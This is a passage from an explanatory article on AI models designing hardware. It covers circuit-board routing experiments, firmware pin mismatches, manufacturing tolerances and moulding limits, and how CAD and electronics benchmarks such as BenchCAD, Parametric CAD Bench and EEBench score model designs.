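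|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time, with feedback | 65% | 91% | 1.3 |
| A full list of actions written in advance | 19% | 81% | 16.3 |
| Tracks written straight into the board file | 2% | 55% | 34.6 |

In the middle row, the model had the same KiCad operations as in the row above and completed nearly as many connections, but far fewer of its boards passed. The successful method supplied both the updated board and the rule-check results, which together more than tripled the pass rate. The experiment did not measure how much each contributed.

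Rule-check results are useful because they are specific. Suppose the check finds a gap of 0.12 millimetres between a data track and a power pad, where the rules require 0.20. The model can use this result to identify the two conflicting objects, locate them, and calculate that they need another 0.08 millimetres between them. If there is free space beside the track, the model can move the track and run the check again. Otherwise, it may have to route the track on the other side of the board or remove another track that it drew twenty steps earlier.

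Bigger boards more often require that second kind of repair, and GPT-5.4 passed none of the ten medium-sized boards in the test, even with five attempts at each. It was also slow, averaging 231 seconds on a small board, because every action needed a new response from the model. A far smaller neural network, which Song and colleagues trained on artificial boards by rewarding good routes, needed about two seconds and passed 86 percent of the small boards.

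By November, a different division of labour had produced much better results. *PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has ordinary software first plan the order of the connections and a corridor for each. KiCad's router then draws the tracks, and a script tries detours when one is blocked. The language model steps in only if the detours fail. It receives pictures of the original board, the coordinates, and a report of where each failed track stopped and what probably blocked it. It then changes the order, moves a corridor, or picks another place for a track to switch layers.

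The table gives the share of boards that passed, with no selection of the best from several finished boards. Freerouting is an open-source automatic router that follows fixed rules. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 are Anthropic models.

| Method | Small boards (99) | Medium boards (10) | Large boards (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freerouting | 75% | 64% | 30% |
| PCBWorld with GPT-5.4 | 42% | 0% | no result |
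| PCBWorld with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| PCBRouteAgent without a language model | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| PCBRouteAgent with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 80% | 10% |
| PCBRouteAgent with Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 100% | 40% |

The small model Haiku went from 34 to 93 percent on small boards when Zhang and colleagues changed the way it worked. Its calls fell from 22,529 to 172 across all 247 boards in the study. The system still needed a language model, because without one it could not finish any medium or large boards. Fixed rules for revising the plan might have partly replaced the model, but Zhang and colleagues did not test any. Their result for medium boards includes retries after failed responses from the model.

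A "large" board in this test is one with more than 100 pads, which is not many. A microcontroller with 60 pins, a memory chip with 8, a USB-C socket with 16 and twenty parts with two pins each need 124 pads in total. The example device would therefore fall into the group where the best system passed four boards out of ten. It would be near the easier end of that group, since PCBWorld's large boards have up to 2,103 pads. A designer could avoid much of the difficulty by using a ready-made module that includes the microcontroller and memory.

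These results weaken Quilter's argument, made in September, that a language model has no way to learn how an early decision affects routing hundreds of moves later. Zhang and colleagues' system reports such effects to the model during the job, and the model often corrects them. But their findings on electrical behaviour support Quilter. Some fully connected boards were routed without regard for differential pairs, which are two tracks that carry opposite versions of one signal and should run close together. USB data travels over such a pair, so even the simple example device has one.

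### Firmware, and pin numbers that have to match

The loop is shorter for firmware. The agent compiles the source code, fixes any lines that cause compiler errors, and then flashes the program (writes it to the device's memory), usually over a USB cable or through a small adapter. To test the result, the agent compares what should have happened with messages the firmware can send back over the cable, such as "button pressed" or the loudness of the sound at the microphone.

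A round of this can take less than a minute and costs almost nothing, while replacing a faulty board may take weeks. The agent still needs hardware to test on, usually a development board at first, and somebody may have to press the button or point a camera at the light.

Testing on a development board can't reveal every mismatch with the final design. Some mismatches can arise because a chip's connections are numbered in two ways. On the example device, the LED might be wired to the chip's 24th physical pin, which the manufacturer calls GPIO 18 (general-purpose input/output). The board layout uses the physical number and the firmware uses the GPIO number. If the model writes 24 in the firmware, the code compiles and the board passes both rule checks, but the light stays off. The firmware may also switch on a pin wired to the microphone's output, so that the two chips drive the same wire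 to conflicting voltages.

A correct pin number in the firmware can become wrong during board layout. Many GPIO pins are interchangeable, and swapping two of them is a good way to uncross two tracks. pcbGPT's circuit code explicitly allows this. But unless somebody updates the firmware after a swap, a program that worked on the development board fails on the finished device.

How hard the mistake is to fix depends on the pin. An LED works on almost any GPIO pin, so the agent can correct one number and flash the device again. A microphone with an analogue output needs one of the few pins that can measure a voltage. If the board connects it to another pin, no firmware can read it properly, and the repair requires a soldered wire or a new board. An agent can prevent most of these errors by keeping a single list of pin assignments and generating both the schematic and the firmware's definitions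 from it, which is easier when the circuit is already code. Anthropic's November post on devices designed by Claude has a section on "downstream effects".

### What OpenAI has confirmed about its own device

凤凰网's account of OpenAI's post lists what Astra designed but gives much less detail about how, so the right-hand column of this table is based on the systems described above and on normal engineering practice.

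| Step | Reported for OpenAI's device | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the case | Astra designed the case and its internal structure | It used CAD code, a CAD program on the screen, or both |
| Reading datasheets | Astra chose the components | It consulted their datasheets |
| Schematic and netlist | Astra designed the connections | It recorded them in a schematic or in circuit code |
| Placement and routing | Astra arranged the board to fit the case | It used KiCad or similar software, possibly with an automatic router |
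| Checks and revisions | No details | It ran rule checks and corrected the errors |
| Firmware | Astra generated it, along with the software link to Codex | It compiled the code and tested it on a development board or a prototype |

Astra very likely used rule checks, because the software makes them easy to run and few of GPT-5.4's boards passed without feedback. Astra is a much stronger model, but it would have had little reason to work without that feedback. Computer use almost certainly played some part, since OpenAI described the project as a test of it. It is unclear which programs Astra operated and how much it did by writing code instead.

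Whether Astra used an automatic router is the most uncertain of them, and it affects how impressive the board is. OpenAI's condition ruled out direct human edits, but not routing software such as Freerouting. If Astra used a router to draw the tracks, its own contribution to the board was choosing the parts, designing the circuit and placing the components. If it drew the tracks itself, it also did a task that GPT-5.4 had failed on every medium-sized board a few months earlier.

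## What did the AI get wrong about manufacturing?

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra did not always take full account of the manufacturer's production limits, the required tolerances, or the details that matter during assembly. OpenAI added that these failings had helped it see where future models need to improve. Neither 凤凰网 nor Blanco names a part that had to change.

Because of these failings, the device most likely still needs several rounds of review and changes before production, as the Chinese reports state. Blanco places these rounds before the final prototype, but the same article later also describes the human engineers' corrections as necessary for moving to production. The flaws therefore did not stop a factory from building a small batch.

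The three cases below are illustrations based on the palm-sized USB device from earlier. No one has reported these faults in OpenAI's device.

### A wall too thin to mould

Suppose the model designs a case with walls 0.6 millimetres thick to keep the device small. Some 3D printers can print walls this thin, so the prototypes look fine. But in injection moulding, the molten plastic starts to harden as soon as it touches the mould. The cooling time grows roughly with the square of the thickness, so a 0.6-millimetre wall hardens about eleven times as fast as a 2-millimetre one ((2 ÷ 0.6)² ≈ 11). The plastic may set before it reaches the far corner, which leaves a hole or a ragged edge.

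A moulder can fill thinner walls by using higher pressure, a runnier plastic or more entry points. The minimum thickness therefore depends on the material, the size of the part and the factory's machines, so a model can't work it out from the shape of the case alone.

Thickening the walls also affects other parts. The thin-walled case is 52.2 millimetres long, which leaves a clearance of 0.5 millimetres at each end of a 50-millimetre board. If the designer thickens the walls inwards to 1.5 millimetres, the cavity shrinks to 49.2 millimetres and the board no longer fits. Thickening them outwards makes the case 54 millimetres long, but the USB socket then sits 0.9 millimetres deeper in its opening, and the plug may not go all the way in.

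CAD software will draw a wall of any thickness. Moulded parts have an equivalent of the design-rule check, but someone has to run it with limits for the chosen plastic.

### Parts that match their drawings but do not fit

Tolerances can cause trouble even when every part is correct. The button on the example device sits above a small switch on the circuit board. When the button isn't pressed, its cap should be 0.5 millimetres above the switch. Three dimensions determine that gap.

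| Dimension | Nominal value (mm) | Tolerance (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Space in the case, from the posts under the board to the cap | 5.00 | ±0.25 |
| Thickness of the board | 1.60 | ±0.15 |
| Height of the switch | 2.90 | ±0.20 |

The nominal gap is 5.00 − 1.60 − 2.90 = 0.50 millimetres. In the worst case, the tolerances add up to 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.60 millimetres, which is more than the gap, so the parts can collide. If the space in the case measures 4.75 millimetres, the board 1.75 and the switch 3.10, all three parts would pass their own inspections, but they would overlap by 0.10 millimetres and the cap would push on the switch before anyone touched it.

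A shallow case is unlikely, though, to be paired with both a thick board and a tall switch. The other common method, the root sum of squares, allows for this by adding the squares of the tolerances and taking the square root of the total: √(0.25² + 0.15² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.35 millimetres. By this calculation, almost every unit has a gap of at least 0.15 millimetres.

Engineers use the worst case when a single collision would be dangerous or very expensive, when only a few dimensions are involved, or when they don't know how a supplier's parts vary. With a long chain of dimensions, the worst case requires large gaps or very tight, expensive tolerances. The root sum of squares is better for long chains in large production runs, if the company can accept a few rejects. This method assumes that the dimensions vary independently and that each one centres on its nominal value. In this example, parts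 would collide in about one unit in 90,000 if each tolerance equalled three standard deviations of a normal distribution.

Real parts often don't meet the assumption about centring, because all the cases from one mould share that mould's errors. Suppose the mould consistently produces a space of 4.80 millimetres, which is within tolerance. The chance of a collision rises to about one in 6,300. If all the boards in that production run also measure 1.72 millimetres, the chance rises to about one in 290. A run of 10,000 devices would then contain about 35 with a collision, but a batch of 20 prototypes with the same errors would have a 93 percent chance of containing none. Med Device Online's *Biopsy Device Manufacturing*, an article supplied by SMC Ltd., describes the same problem in medical devices, where slight variations in materials and components compound across an assembly.

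A language model can easily do this arithmetic. It is harder to identify the three dimensions that determine the gap, one each in the case model, the board specification and the switch's datasheet, and then to find out what accuracy each supplier can achieve. In the CAD assembly, every part normally has its nominal size, so the gap measures exactly 0.5 millimetres and the software finds no collision.

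A human designer would also have to choose between a larger gap and a soft pad. Increasing the nominal gap to 0.7 millimetres would prevent collisions even in the worst case, but the gap could then be as large as 1.3 millimetres, and the button might feel loose. A soft pad between the cap and the switch would absorb much of the variation, but it adds a part to buy and fit.

In Blanco's hypothetical example of a tolerance error, the model places a USB-C connector 2 millimetres from the edge of the case and leaves no room for variation in the moulding. This type of error is realistic, but the distance is not very convincing, because moulding tolerances on a case this small are usually a few tenths of a millimetre.

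### A screw that no tool can reach

A screw holding the board might be centred 3 millimetres from a tall inner wall. Its head is 4 millimetres wide, so it would clear the wall by 1 millimetre, and the finished assembly would look right on screen. But a powered screwdriver with a bit holder 7 millimetres wide needs 3.5 millimetres on each side of the screw's centre, so the holder would hit the wall before the bit reached the screw.

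An engineer building five prototypes can pick up a thin hand screwdriver and spend an extra minute on each unit. Over 10,000 units, that minute adds 167 hours of work. A model can catch the problem by adding the tool to the CAD assembly and moving it along its path, but only if it has information on which tool the factory uses and which parts are already in place at that step.

Clay Tech's *A finished prototype does not mean a factory can build it instantly* (2022), by an engineer who has worked at companies with and without their own factories, explains why such details matter on an assembly line. Workers may assemble a different product the next day and know only what is in their written instructions. Most designs need some rework before workers can assemble them efficiently.

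Human teams often make this kind of mistake too. According to Clay Tech, most companies without a factory build a prototype, demonstrate it and raise money before they consult a factory about manufacturing. In the worst case, they have to redo everything except the core of the product. Astra's failings are therefore unsurprising in a side project that took less than a week to design.

The reports do not mention whether OpenAI's employees gave Astra the manufacturer's guidelines. If they did, Astra lost track of requirements it had, which is a serious weakness in a model meant to handle a whole design. If they did not, Astra had to guess at the factory's limits and should have asked for them, as an experienced engineer would have.

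### Keil's argument that design is the easy part

Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Keil (2026) predicted that AI would soon surpass human hardware engineers at design but would still have much left to do. The central claim of the essay, *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, published on the site of the investment firm a16z, is that information is lost in both directions between the digital and physical worlds. A machine never reproduces a CAD file exactly, and measurements capture only part of the resulting object. For example, a wall that is 2 millimetres thick in the file might be 1.94 at one end of the real part and 2.03 at the other, and someone who measured only the middle would miss the difference.

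Keil sorts the difficulties into levels numbered like university courses. At the 101 level, a designer chooses off-the-shelf parts, makes sure they work together, and buys them. Even this can hold up a skilled team. In 2006, SpaceX had to delay an engine test of its Falcon 1 rocket on a Pacific island because it needed a capacitor that was in stock only at a shop about 6,000 miles away.

The 201 level adds custom parts. To make a metal bracket on a computer-controlled cutting machine, a machinist turns the CAD file into machine instructions and chooses the block of metal, the way to hold it, the tools and the cutting strategy. Keil calls this an artisanal process, and the variation it introduces leads to errors. OpenAI's prototypes needed at least one custom part besides the circuit board, since Astra designed the case, but a 3D-printed case would have avoided most of this work.

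At the 301 level, parts from different people have to fit together. Keil describes the same problem as the gap above the switch, where every part meets its drawing but the assembly fails because the errors compound or share a cause. The teams also have to agree on requirements and deliver their parts on time. The 401 level adds outside suppliers, which provide other inputs or particularly complex assemblies.

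Keil created LuxoBench, a test in which models help to build a desk lamp. In October, Keil concluded that they were "still not quite ready for primetime hardware engineering". The prediction that models will soon be superhuman at design rests on steady gains in benchmark scores. Those gains are good evidence that the models are improving, but most benchmarks score a design without anyone mass-producing it.

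The essay's title depends on a narrow meaning of "design". An engineer would normally count a wall that no factory can mould as a design error. If designing a product includes making it possible to manufacture, Astra had not finished designing its device, and what Keil calls the "easy part" includes some of the hard part. Keil seems to partly accept this, since even the 101 level includes checking that the design can be built.

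### How much could better data fix?

Another view is that Astra's failings came from missing data, and that a model with the factory's rules and measurements would avoid them. The routing experiment with GPT-5.4 supports this, since feedback after each action more than tripled the share of small boards that passed. A moulding company could similarly supply its minimum wall thicknesses, and software could check the case against them.

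Models have also improved quickly at fitting parts together. Anthropic's *Testing Claude on real-world electronics design* (2026), a post about the company's three prototypes, reports that the models the company tested a little over a year earlier struggled to design components that fit together and could not reliably lay out a circuit board. By November 2026, Claude was designing working devices. This is a large gain, but the devices were prototypes, so it tells us little about tolerances in a run of thousands.

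Some of the missing data does not exist until someone makes the part. Clay Tech's *One prototype is never enough, and here's why* (2022) gives the example of circuit boards that warp. A board's layers are made of different materials that expand by different amounts when heated, so careless heating or cooling can bend it. Warping can break small components or leave them with poor solder joints. The risk depends largely on the board's size and the temperature, but nobody can be sure whether a board will warp until they try. Good assembly shops order extra bare boards and spare parts for a trial run, though they rarely list this among their services.

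The same post describes a multilayer board that arrived with the copper missing from an entire inner layer because the board manufacturers had mixed up their data. The engineer spent about two days mounting parts, checking signals and probing the circuit, then removed every part and found the fault by testing the connections on the bare board. Better design files would not have prevented this. Clay Tech recommends ordering a spare bare board because one would have made the fault much quicker to find.

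The table compares these problems by the information that would have prevented or revealed them.

| Problem | Information needed | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Wall too thin to mould | Minimum thickness for the plastic and the part | Before design, from the moulder |
| Parts that collide | Tolerances that each supplier can hold | Before design, from the suppliers |
| A mould that makes every case slightly too shallow | Measurements of moulded cases | After the factory has made the mould |
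| Screw out of reach | The factory's tools and order of assembly | Before design, from the assembler |
| Warped board | Results of a trial run | After the board maker has made some boards |
| Missing copper layer | An electrical test of the delivered board | After delivery |

The missing-data view explains OpenAI's admission better than Keil's argument does. People already know most of the factory's production limits, tolerances and assembly methods, and much of this information would fit in a document that a model could read before it starts. The information may still be hard to get, because factories have little reason to publish their limits in detail and some of a machinist's choices may never have been written down.

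Keil's argument is stronger for problems that show up only in physical parts. A model can use measurements of a warped board as well as an engineer can, but someone has to pay for the board, wait for it and measure it. If each round of prototypes takes a month, four rounds take four months, however quickly the model revises the design. Better models could reduce the number of rounds by predicting more problems in advance, and factories could send back more detailed measurements, but neither change would make the first moulded case arrive sooner.

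### From a working batch to a product for sale

Even after correcting all three failings, OpenAI would still need to have the device certified before selling it, which involves showing that it meets legal requirements, for example on radio interference and electrical safety. Even a USB device with no radio transmitter has to keep its unwanted emissions below set limits, and further rules apply to devices with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Companies can generally build and test prototypes before approval, so the fact that OpenAI had a batch made is not evidence that the device would pass.

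Requirements for wireless devices differ between countries. Clay Tech's *Don't Get Fancy On A Product That Won't Sell A Million Units* (2022) describes a hypothetical product that passes in Japan but fails in Europe, where a fix would cost $15,200. If the company expected to sell 2,000 units in Europe, the fix would add $7.60 to the cost of each, and the company might do better not to sell there. A late change to the board can also mean paying for the certification test again.

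Reliability testing checks whether the device keeps working. If someone presses the talk button 100 times a day, 250 days a year, the button has to survive 75,000 presses in three years. A machine that presses it once a second can reach that number in about 21 hours. Engineers also drop devices, plug and unplug their cables, and expose them to heat, cold, humidity and static electricity.

A small batch can reveal a common weakness, but it cannot show that failures are rare. If 20 units all pass a test, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 units without a failure. The units should also come from the production process, because a moulded case may break in a different place from a printed one.

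Yield is the share of finished units that work well enough to sell. To measure it, the company needs criteria for which units are good enough to ship and a way to inspect each one. Clay Tech notes that these inspections also affect the design, since an electrical test may need a suitable connector and a mechanical test may need somewhere to hold the device. If a unit costs $20 to build and 90 percent pass, each saleable unit costs $22.22, unless the factory can repair the others cheaply.

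The sale price also has to cover purchasing, moulds, process control, shipping, and the jigs that hold parts during assembly and testing. Clay Tech puts the cost of remaking a mould or similar tooling at $7,600. That adds 76 cents per unit over 10,000 units but $76 per unit over 100, so a company making only a few prototypes usually avoids moulds.

GISuser's *A Hardware Checklist for Your First Production Run* (2026) says that before the first production run, the company and the factory also have to agree on what the factory will build, how it will check the result, and which changes need approval. A device's electronics and software can work while its enclosure, mounting points and assembly instructions are still unsettled.

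No general technical standard determines when a design is ready for mass production. Clay Tech's *No one really knows when to greenlight mass production* (2022) treats it as a management decision and warns against going ahead just because the device currently works. A working unit shows only that development is on schedule. The "several rounds" that OpenAI's device still needs are therefore a rough estimate of the remaining work, and the number could grow once a factory starts making parts in large numbers.

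## How well do AI models do on tests of engineering design?

OpenAI's post about the device also included two scores from BenchCAD 2.0, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that covers mechanical parts and circuit boards. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.594 out of 1 at its highest reasoning setting, and that a newer internal model averaged 0.875. The newer model fell 0.125 short of a perfect score, less than a third of Astra's 0.406 shortfall. OpenAI has not shared details about the newer model.

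A partly correct shape can earn partial credit, so Astra's average of 0.594 does not necessarily mean that it got 59 percent of the tasks right. A model could average 0.6 by making six perfect parts and four useless ones, or by making ten parts with a serious fault in each. An engineer might not be able to use any of those ten.

### The tasks in the original BenchCAD

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the first version of *BenchCAD* from 17,900 CadQuery programs, each of which makes one mechanical part. The parts belong to 106 families, such as gears, springs, brackets and drill bits. About half the families take their dimensions from published industrial standards. The test has four types of task.

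| Task | What the model receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a part | Pictures of the part from four directions | A CadQuery program that makes the same part |
| Editing a part | A program and a written instruction, such as to increase a radius from 4.5 to 5.85 | The program with only that change |
| Questions about pictures | Pictures and a question, such as how many teeth a gear has | A number |
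| Questions about code | The same question, with the program instead of the pictures | A number |

In May 2026, the leading general-purpose models were bad at rebuilding parts. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.279 on the main measure of shape, and about a fifth of its programs did not run. OpenAI's older o3 averaged 0.50, but only 5.6 percent of its programs ran, so that average must cover only the programs that ran.

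The questions help explain why. The best model scored 0.838 when it could read the program but 0.587 when it had to look at pictures of the same parts. Even the lower score overstates how well the models read pictures, since answers given to a blank picture scored 0.375, presumably because typical proportions are easy to guess.

Models did much better at editing. GPT-5.3 with extended reasoning scored 0.865, where 1 means it made the whole change correctly. But when Zhang, Liu and colleagues replaced the written instruction with a picture of the finished part, the scores of four OpenAI models fell to between 0.04 and 0.34. A picture can show that a cylinder should be thicker, but it doesn't give an exact radius such as 5.85.

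How much help Astra had with OpenAI's device therefore depends partly on what employees gave it to work from. If an employee typed exact dimensions, Astra would have had the kind of task that models could already do well in May. Working from a photograph of a badly fitting case would have been much harder, although the difference may be smaller now because Astra is far more capable than the models in that experiment.

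### What a volume score can hide

BenchCAD's main measure for a rebuilt part is intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that the model's part and the correct part share, divided by the volume that at least one of them fills. For example, if the correct part is a block of 40 × 20 × 10 millimetres and the model makes it only 9 millimetres thick, the two blocks share 7,200 cubic millimetres and together fill 8,000. The model's block scores 0.9, even though it would be loose in a 10-millimetre slot that it was meant to fill.

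Before the comparison, the scoring software centres each part and scales it to a standard length. This is fair to the model, because the pictures in the original test do not show a part's real size. The scaling also means that a part twice the correct size in every direction gets full marks.

The case of the palm-sized USB device described earlier is an example of how this scoring would work on an enclosure. The lower half of the case measures 55 × 35 × 12 millimetres outside, with walls and floor 2 millimetres thick, and contains 7,290 cubic millimetres of plastic. Cutting an opening for the USB socket, 10 millimetres wide and 4 high, removes only 80 cubic millimetres. The scores in the table are calculated from the exact volumes.

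| What the model makes | IoU | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Block 9 mm thick instead of 10 | 0.90 | Not if it has to fill a 10 mm slot |
| Block twice as large in every direction | 1.00 | No |
| Correct block with its length and width swapped | 0.33 | Yes, once someone turns it round |
| USB case without the socket opening | 0.99 | No |
| USB case with walls and floor 1.5 mm thick instead of 2 | 0.77 | Probably, with a looser fit for the board |

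The useless case scores far higher than the usable one. A thin-walled object contains little material, so making its walls slightly thinner removes a large share of it, while leaving out a hole adds almost nothing. Nearly all enclosures are thin-walled, and they often need their holes to work.

The software's grid also limits the precision of the comparison. The grid has 64 cubes along each side, according to the project page by Zhang, Liu and colleagues. If the 55-millimetre case fills the length of the grid, each cube is about 0.86 millimetres wide, which is wider than the 0.5-millimetre clearance around the board.

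The paper describes similar errors by real models. GPT-5.3 rebuilt the body of a hexagonal bolt but left out the thread. Another typical error is a hole 2 millimetres off-centre, which a screw would probably not go through. Mistakes in this category still score at least 0.95.

Good parts also often received bad scores. Designers usually start a part on the horizontal plane, and models followed this convention even when the target stood upright. When the researchers let the scoring software rotate GPT-4o's parts, the average score rose by 0.23 for targets drawn on a vertical plane, but by only 0.05 for targets drawn on the horizontal plane.

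For edits, Zhang, Liu and colleagues correct for the fact that an unedited part already resembles the target. They count only how much of the remaining difference the model removes:

accuracy = (new IoU − original IoU) ÷ (1 − original IoU)

In one task, models had to cut a hole with a radius of 20 millimetres through the flange of a motor's end cap. The untouched part already had an IoU of 0.941. Three of the four models in this case study returned the same incorrect part, with an IoU of 0.961. The corrected accuracy is (0.961 − 0.941) ÷ (1 − 0.941), or about 0.34, which describes a partly correct hole much better.

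The researchers also report whether a program reproduces small features and uses the right modelling operations. These measures would catch the missing thread or socket opening more easily, but a headline score doesn't show which mistakes a model made.

### Versions 2.0 and 2.1

By September 2026, the original test had become too easy for the best models. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported that the model scored 95.9 percent, compared with 83.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's table also lists a score of 84.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on a version of the test with three modifications. AnotherWrapper's *BenchCAD (With Tools)* (2026) lists the Claude result as obtained with tools, meaning that the model could do more than write its answer in one go. OpenAI's table has no such note for Astra, so the gap of more than 11 points between Astra and Claude is only a rough comparison.

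That month, Stevenson (2026) asked in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* whether AI was getting close to complete accuracy in CAD. In October, BenchCAD's makers released a harder version of the test, and Astra's score dropped to 59.4 percent.

BenchCAD 2.0 came out on 12 October. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026), a paper on a competing benchmark, describes what changed. The new tasks include building parts and whole assemblies from engineering drawings with dimensions, and working out an object's design from rendered views. The model can act as an agent in an isolated environment with no internet connection. The BenchCAD project's roadmap for this version mentions tools, feedback from running the code and several rounds of refinement, so a model can notice a missing hole and add it. Version 2.0 also includes circuit board tasks, in which the model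 identifies which points should connect.

These tasks are closer to what Astra had to do for OpenAI's device. A drawing with dimensions specifies a part's real size, unlike the pictures in the first version, and the parts of an assembly have to be positioned correctly relative to one another. Still, the model rebuilds something an engineer has already designed, whereas Astra had no finished case to copy, apart from what it could take from the Codex Micro.

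BenchCAD version 2.1 followed within weeks. *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the new version's core test has 100 cases across six tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 with tools, almost double Fable 5.1's 0.444 in the same configuration. With BenchCAD's standard agent software, Fable 5.2 scored 0.754.

A hundred cases are enough to show that this improvement is real. The two models' scores differ by 0.39, while the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is at most about 0.10 for Fable 5.1 and 0.07 for Fable 5.2, if each case is scored between 0 and 1 and the cases are a random sample of such work. By 20 November, a released model had come close to the 0.875 that OpenAI had reported for its internal model, although the two scores come from different versions of the test.

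### A stricter test in FreeCAD

Parametric CAD Bench v3 penalizes small errors much more heavily. An agent has to work in FreeCAD and save a model with its sketches and modelling steps, so that someone can change a dimension later. A fixed shape without that history fails, even if it looks perfect. Chen, Xia and Mao work at gNucleus AI, which started the benchmark.

The test has 100 tasks. In 30 of them, the agent creates a part from a written description, and in another 30 it creates a part and then makes a modified version. The other 40 start from an engineering drawing. One drawing shows a linkage arm 56 millimetres long, with a 3-millimetre hole at one end and a 2-millimetre hole at the other. The written tasks can be very detailed. One, for a trussed plate with 18 internal openings, specifies 86 dimensions and other parameters.

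The software judges the shape by comparing volume, surface area, the distribution of mass and the positions of the faces. A part gets full credit for volume if the error is at most 0.1 percent, and none if the error reaches 1 percent. If the outer dimensions are wrong by 10 percent or more, the whole geometry score is zero. The block that was 9 millimetres thick instead of 10 would therefore score 0 for geometry on this test and 0.9 on the original BenchCAD.

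The USB case without its socket opening would also score lower, at most 0.65 compared with an IoU of 0.99. Its volume is 1.1 percent too large, so it would get no credit for volume, which makes up 35 percent of the basic geometry score.

The test also measures whether the part has the specified dimensions, and combines the result with the geometry score. The results from 24 September 2026 cover 13 combinations of model and agent software. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best, scoring 61.03 percent overall and 84.66 percent on the drawings. It averaged about 45 percent on the 60 tasks that started from text, if every task counts equally.

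A model does better with a drawing than with a complete written specification, although models in the original BenchCAD had so much trouble with pictures. These drawings include the dimensions, and the written tasks make different demands. For the trussed plate, the software checks 78 of the 86 parameters in the sketches and modelling steps, and only 8 on the finished shape. An agent that makes a correct plate in an unexpected way can lose credit because the software cannot find the dimensions. The way the plate was modelled would matter to someone who had to alter it every few weeks, but not to someone who wanted to print it once.

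The references that Chen and colleagues score against have a median of 6 modelling steps and a maximum of 20. A simple two-piece enclosure might need 20 steps for its shells, posts, ribs, openings and clips. The tasks also do not require a part to fit around a circuit board that is still changing. Chen and colleagues caution that a part that passes their checks is not necessarily ready to manufacture.

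### Tests of whether a design works

Tests that compare a design with a reference have a basic weakness, because a good design may look quite different. Some newer tests instead check what a part does.

Chen and colleagues describe CAD-bench, a separate benchmark from 2026 with 17 tasks, ranging from basic solids to matching threads and gear trains. Its software checks dimensions, analyses the threads and simulates how rigid parts move together. The software would presumably reject a pair of gears whose teeth pass through each other. The animation of Astra's car transmission was not enough to rule out this fault.

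*CADEngBench* (2026) tests whether an AI's CAD model responds predictably when someone changes a parameter, deforms under load like the reference, and connects to other parts through valid joints. In August, AI models still struggled with precise assembly and with edits that had to preserve a part's function. These results predate Astra, so they are better evidence of which tasks are difficult than of what the best AI models can do now.

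Comparing shapes would be almost useless in electronics, because two boards can have their components in completely different places and work equally well, while a good board with one track removed may not work at all. EEBench, a test of agents on electrical engineering, therefore relies largely on engineering checks. Engineers often depend on experience and intuition, but its makers had to turn "good design" into rules that software can apply. They used a constraint solver, circuit simulation, and electrical-rule and design-rule checks.

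Posch reports that Astra scored 69.3 percent, plus or minus 10 points, on EEBench in September 2026. This was about the same as Claude Opus 5's score, but Astra cost less and took less time. EEBench covers more than OpenAI's KiCad demonstration, which involved making a board from a finished schematic, only one of many steps in EEBench's definition of hardware engineering.

The 10-point margin of error puts Astra's score anywhere between about 59 and 79 percent, so the test cannot distinguish between two models that perform similarly. If the margin represents 95 percent confidence and every task is marked either right or wrong, it corresponds to about 80 results.

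EEBench has also drawn criticism because the people who run it also develop atopile, a tool for designing circuits in code. They created the benchmark partly to choose a model for their own agent, and one online commenter dismissed it as a thinly veiled advertisement. They do have an interest in showing that agents work well with atopile, which is a reason to be careful with the 69.3 percent as a measure of electrical engineering in general, since Astra might do better or worse in other software. There is less reason to distrust the comparison between Astra and Opus 5, because atopile's developers gain little from favouring either company. They also conclude that there is still a long way to go, which makes it less likely that the benchmark is just an advertisement.

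EDA Bench uses more ordinary design software. It has 35 tasks in KiCad and scores the results by their electrical function. If the tasks count equally, each is worth almost 3 points out of 100, so a difference of a few points between two models could come from a single task.

### Why the results range from 12 to 96 percent

Astra scored 95.9 percent on the original BenchCAD, 69.3 percent on EEBench and 59.4 percent on BenchCAD 2.0, all within about two months. No model scored above 12 percent on GDPx, which appeared the day before OpenAI's post.

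In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) test models in eleven fields where they expect advanced AI to be worth the most money: hardware design, chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, materials science, software engineering, alignment, and AI that improves itself. The low overall score of 12 percent shows that the tasks are hard, but it is little evidence of how well models design hardware. If the fields count equally, their scores add up to 132 percentage points, so the hardware score could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

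Test makers also choose how hard to make a test. A benchmark on which every model scores 96 percent is no longer useful for comparing them, so its makers replace it with a harder one, as happened with BenchCAD. Kan and his co-authors deliberately set GDPx at the limit of what models can do. The same model may therefore score low on a new benchmark and high on an old one.

The scoring rule can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a model gets each dimension of a part right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the test gives partial credit for each correct dimension, the model averages 95 percent. If every dimension has to be right, it passes a part with 10 dimensions about 60 percent of the time and a part with 86, like the trussed plate, about 1 percent of the time. Manufacturing standards are closer to the strict rule, at least for the dimensions that matter, because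 a case with one wrong dimension out of ten may not close.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. *Benchmarks for AI Models and Agents on CAD Tasks*, by hodgesj, reports that changing only the agent software shifted scores on the first version of Parametric CAD Bench by roughly 10 percent in either direction. GPT-5.5 led that version with 0.832. The best overall result on v3 is lower, but gNucleus AI has since tightened the checks and added new types of task, so the lower score does not mean that models got worse. Spending ranged from $3 to $170 for each combination of model and software.

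A model's score also depends on whether it was trained on similar parts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a very small model, with about two billion parameters, on BenchCAD's own part families. Its score for rebuilding parts rose from 0.008 to 0.768, about twice that of the best large general-purpose model in May. A version trained without ten of the families scored 0.46 on parts from those ten, while the version trained on them scored 0.82.

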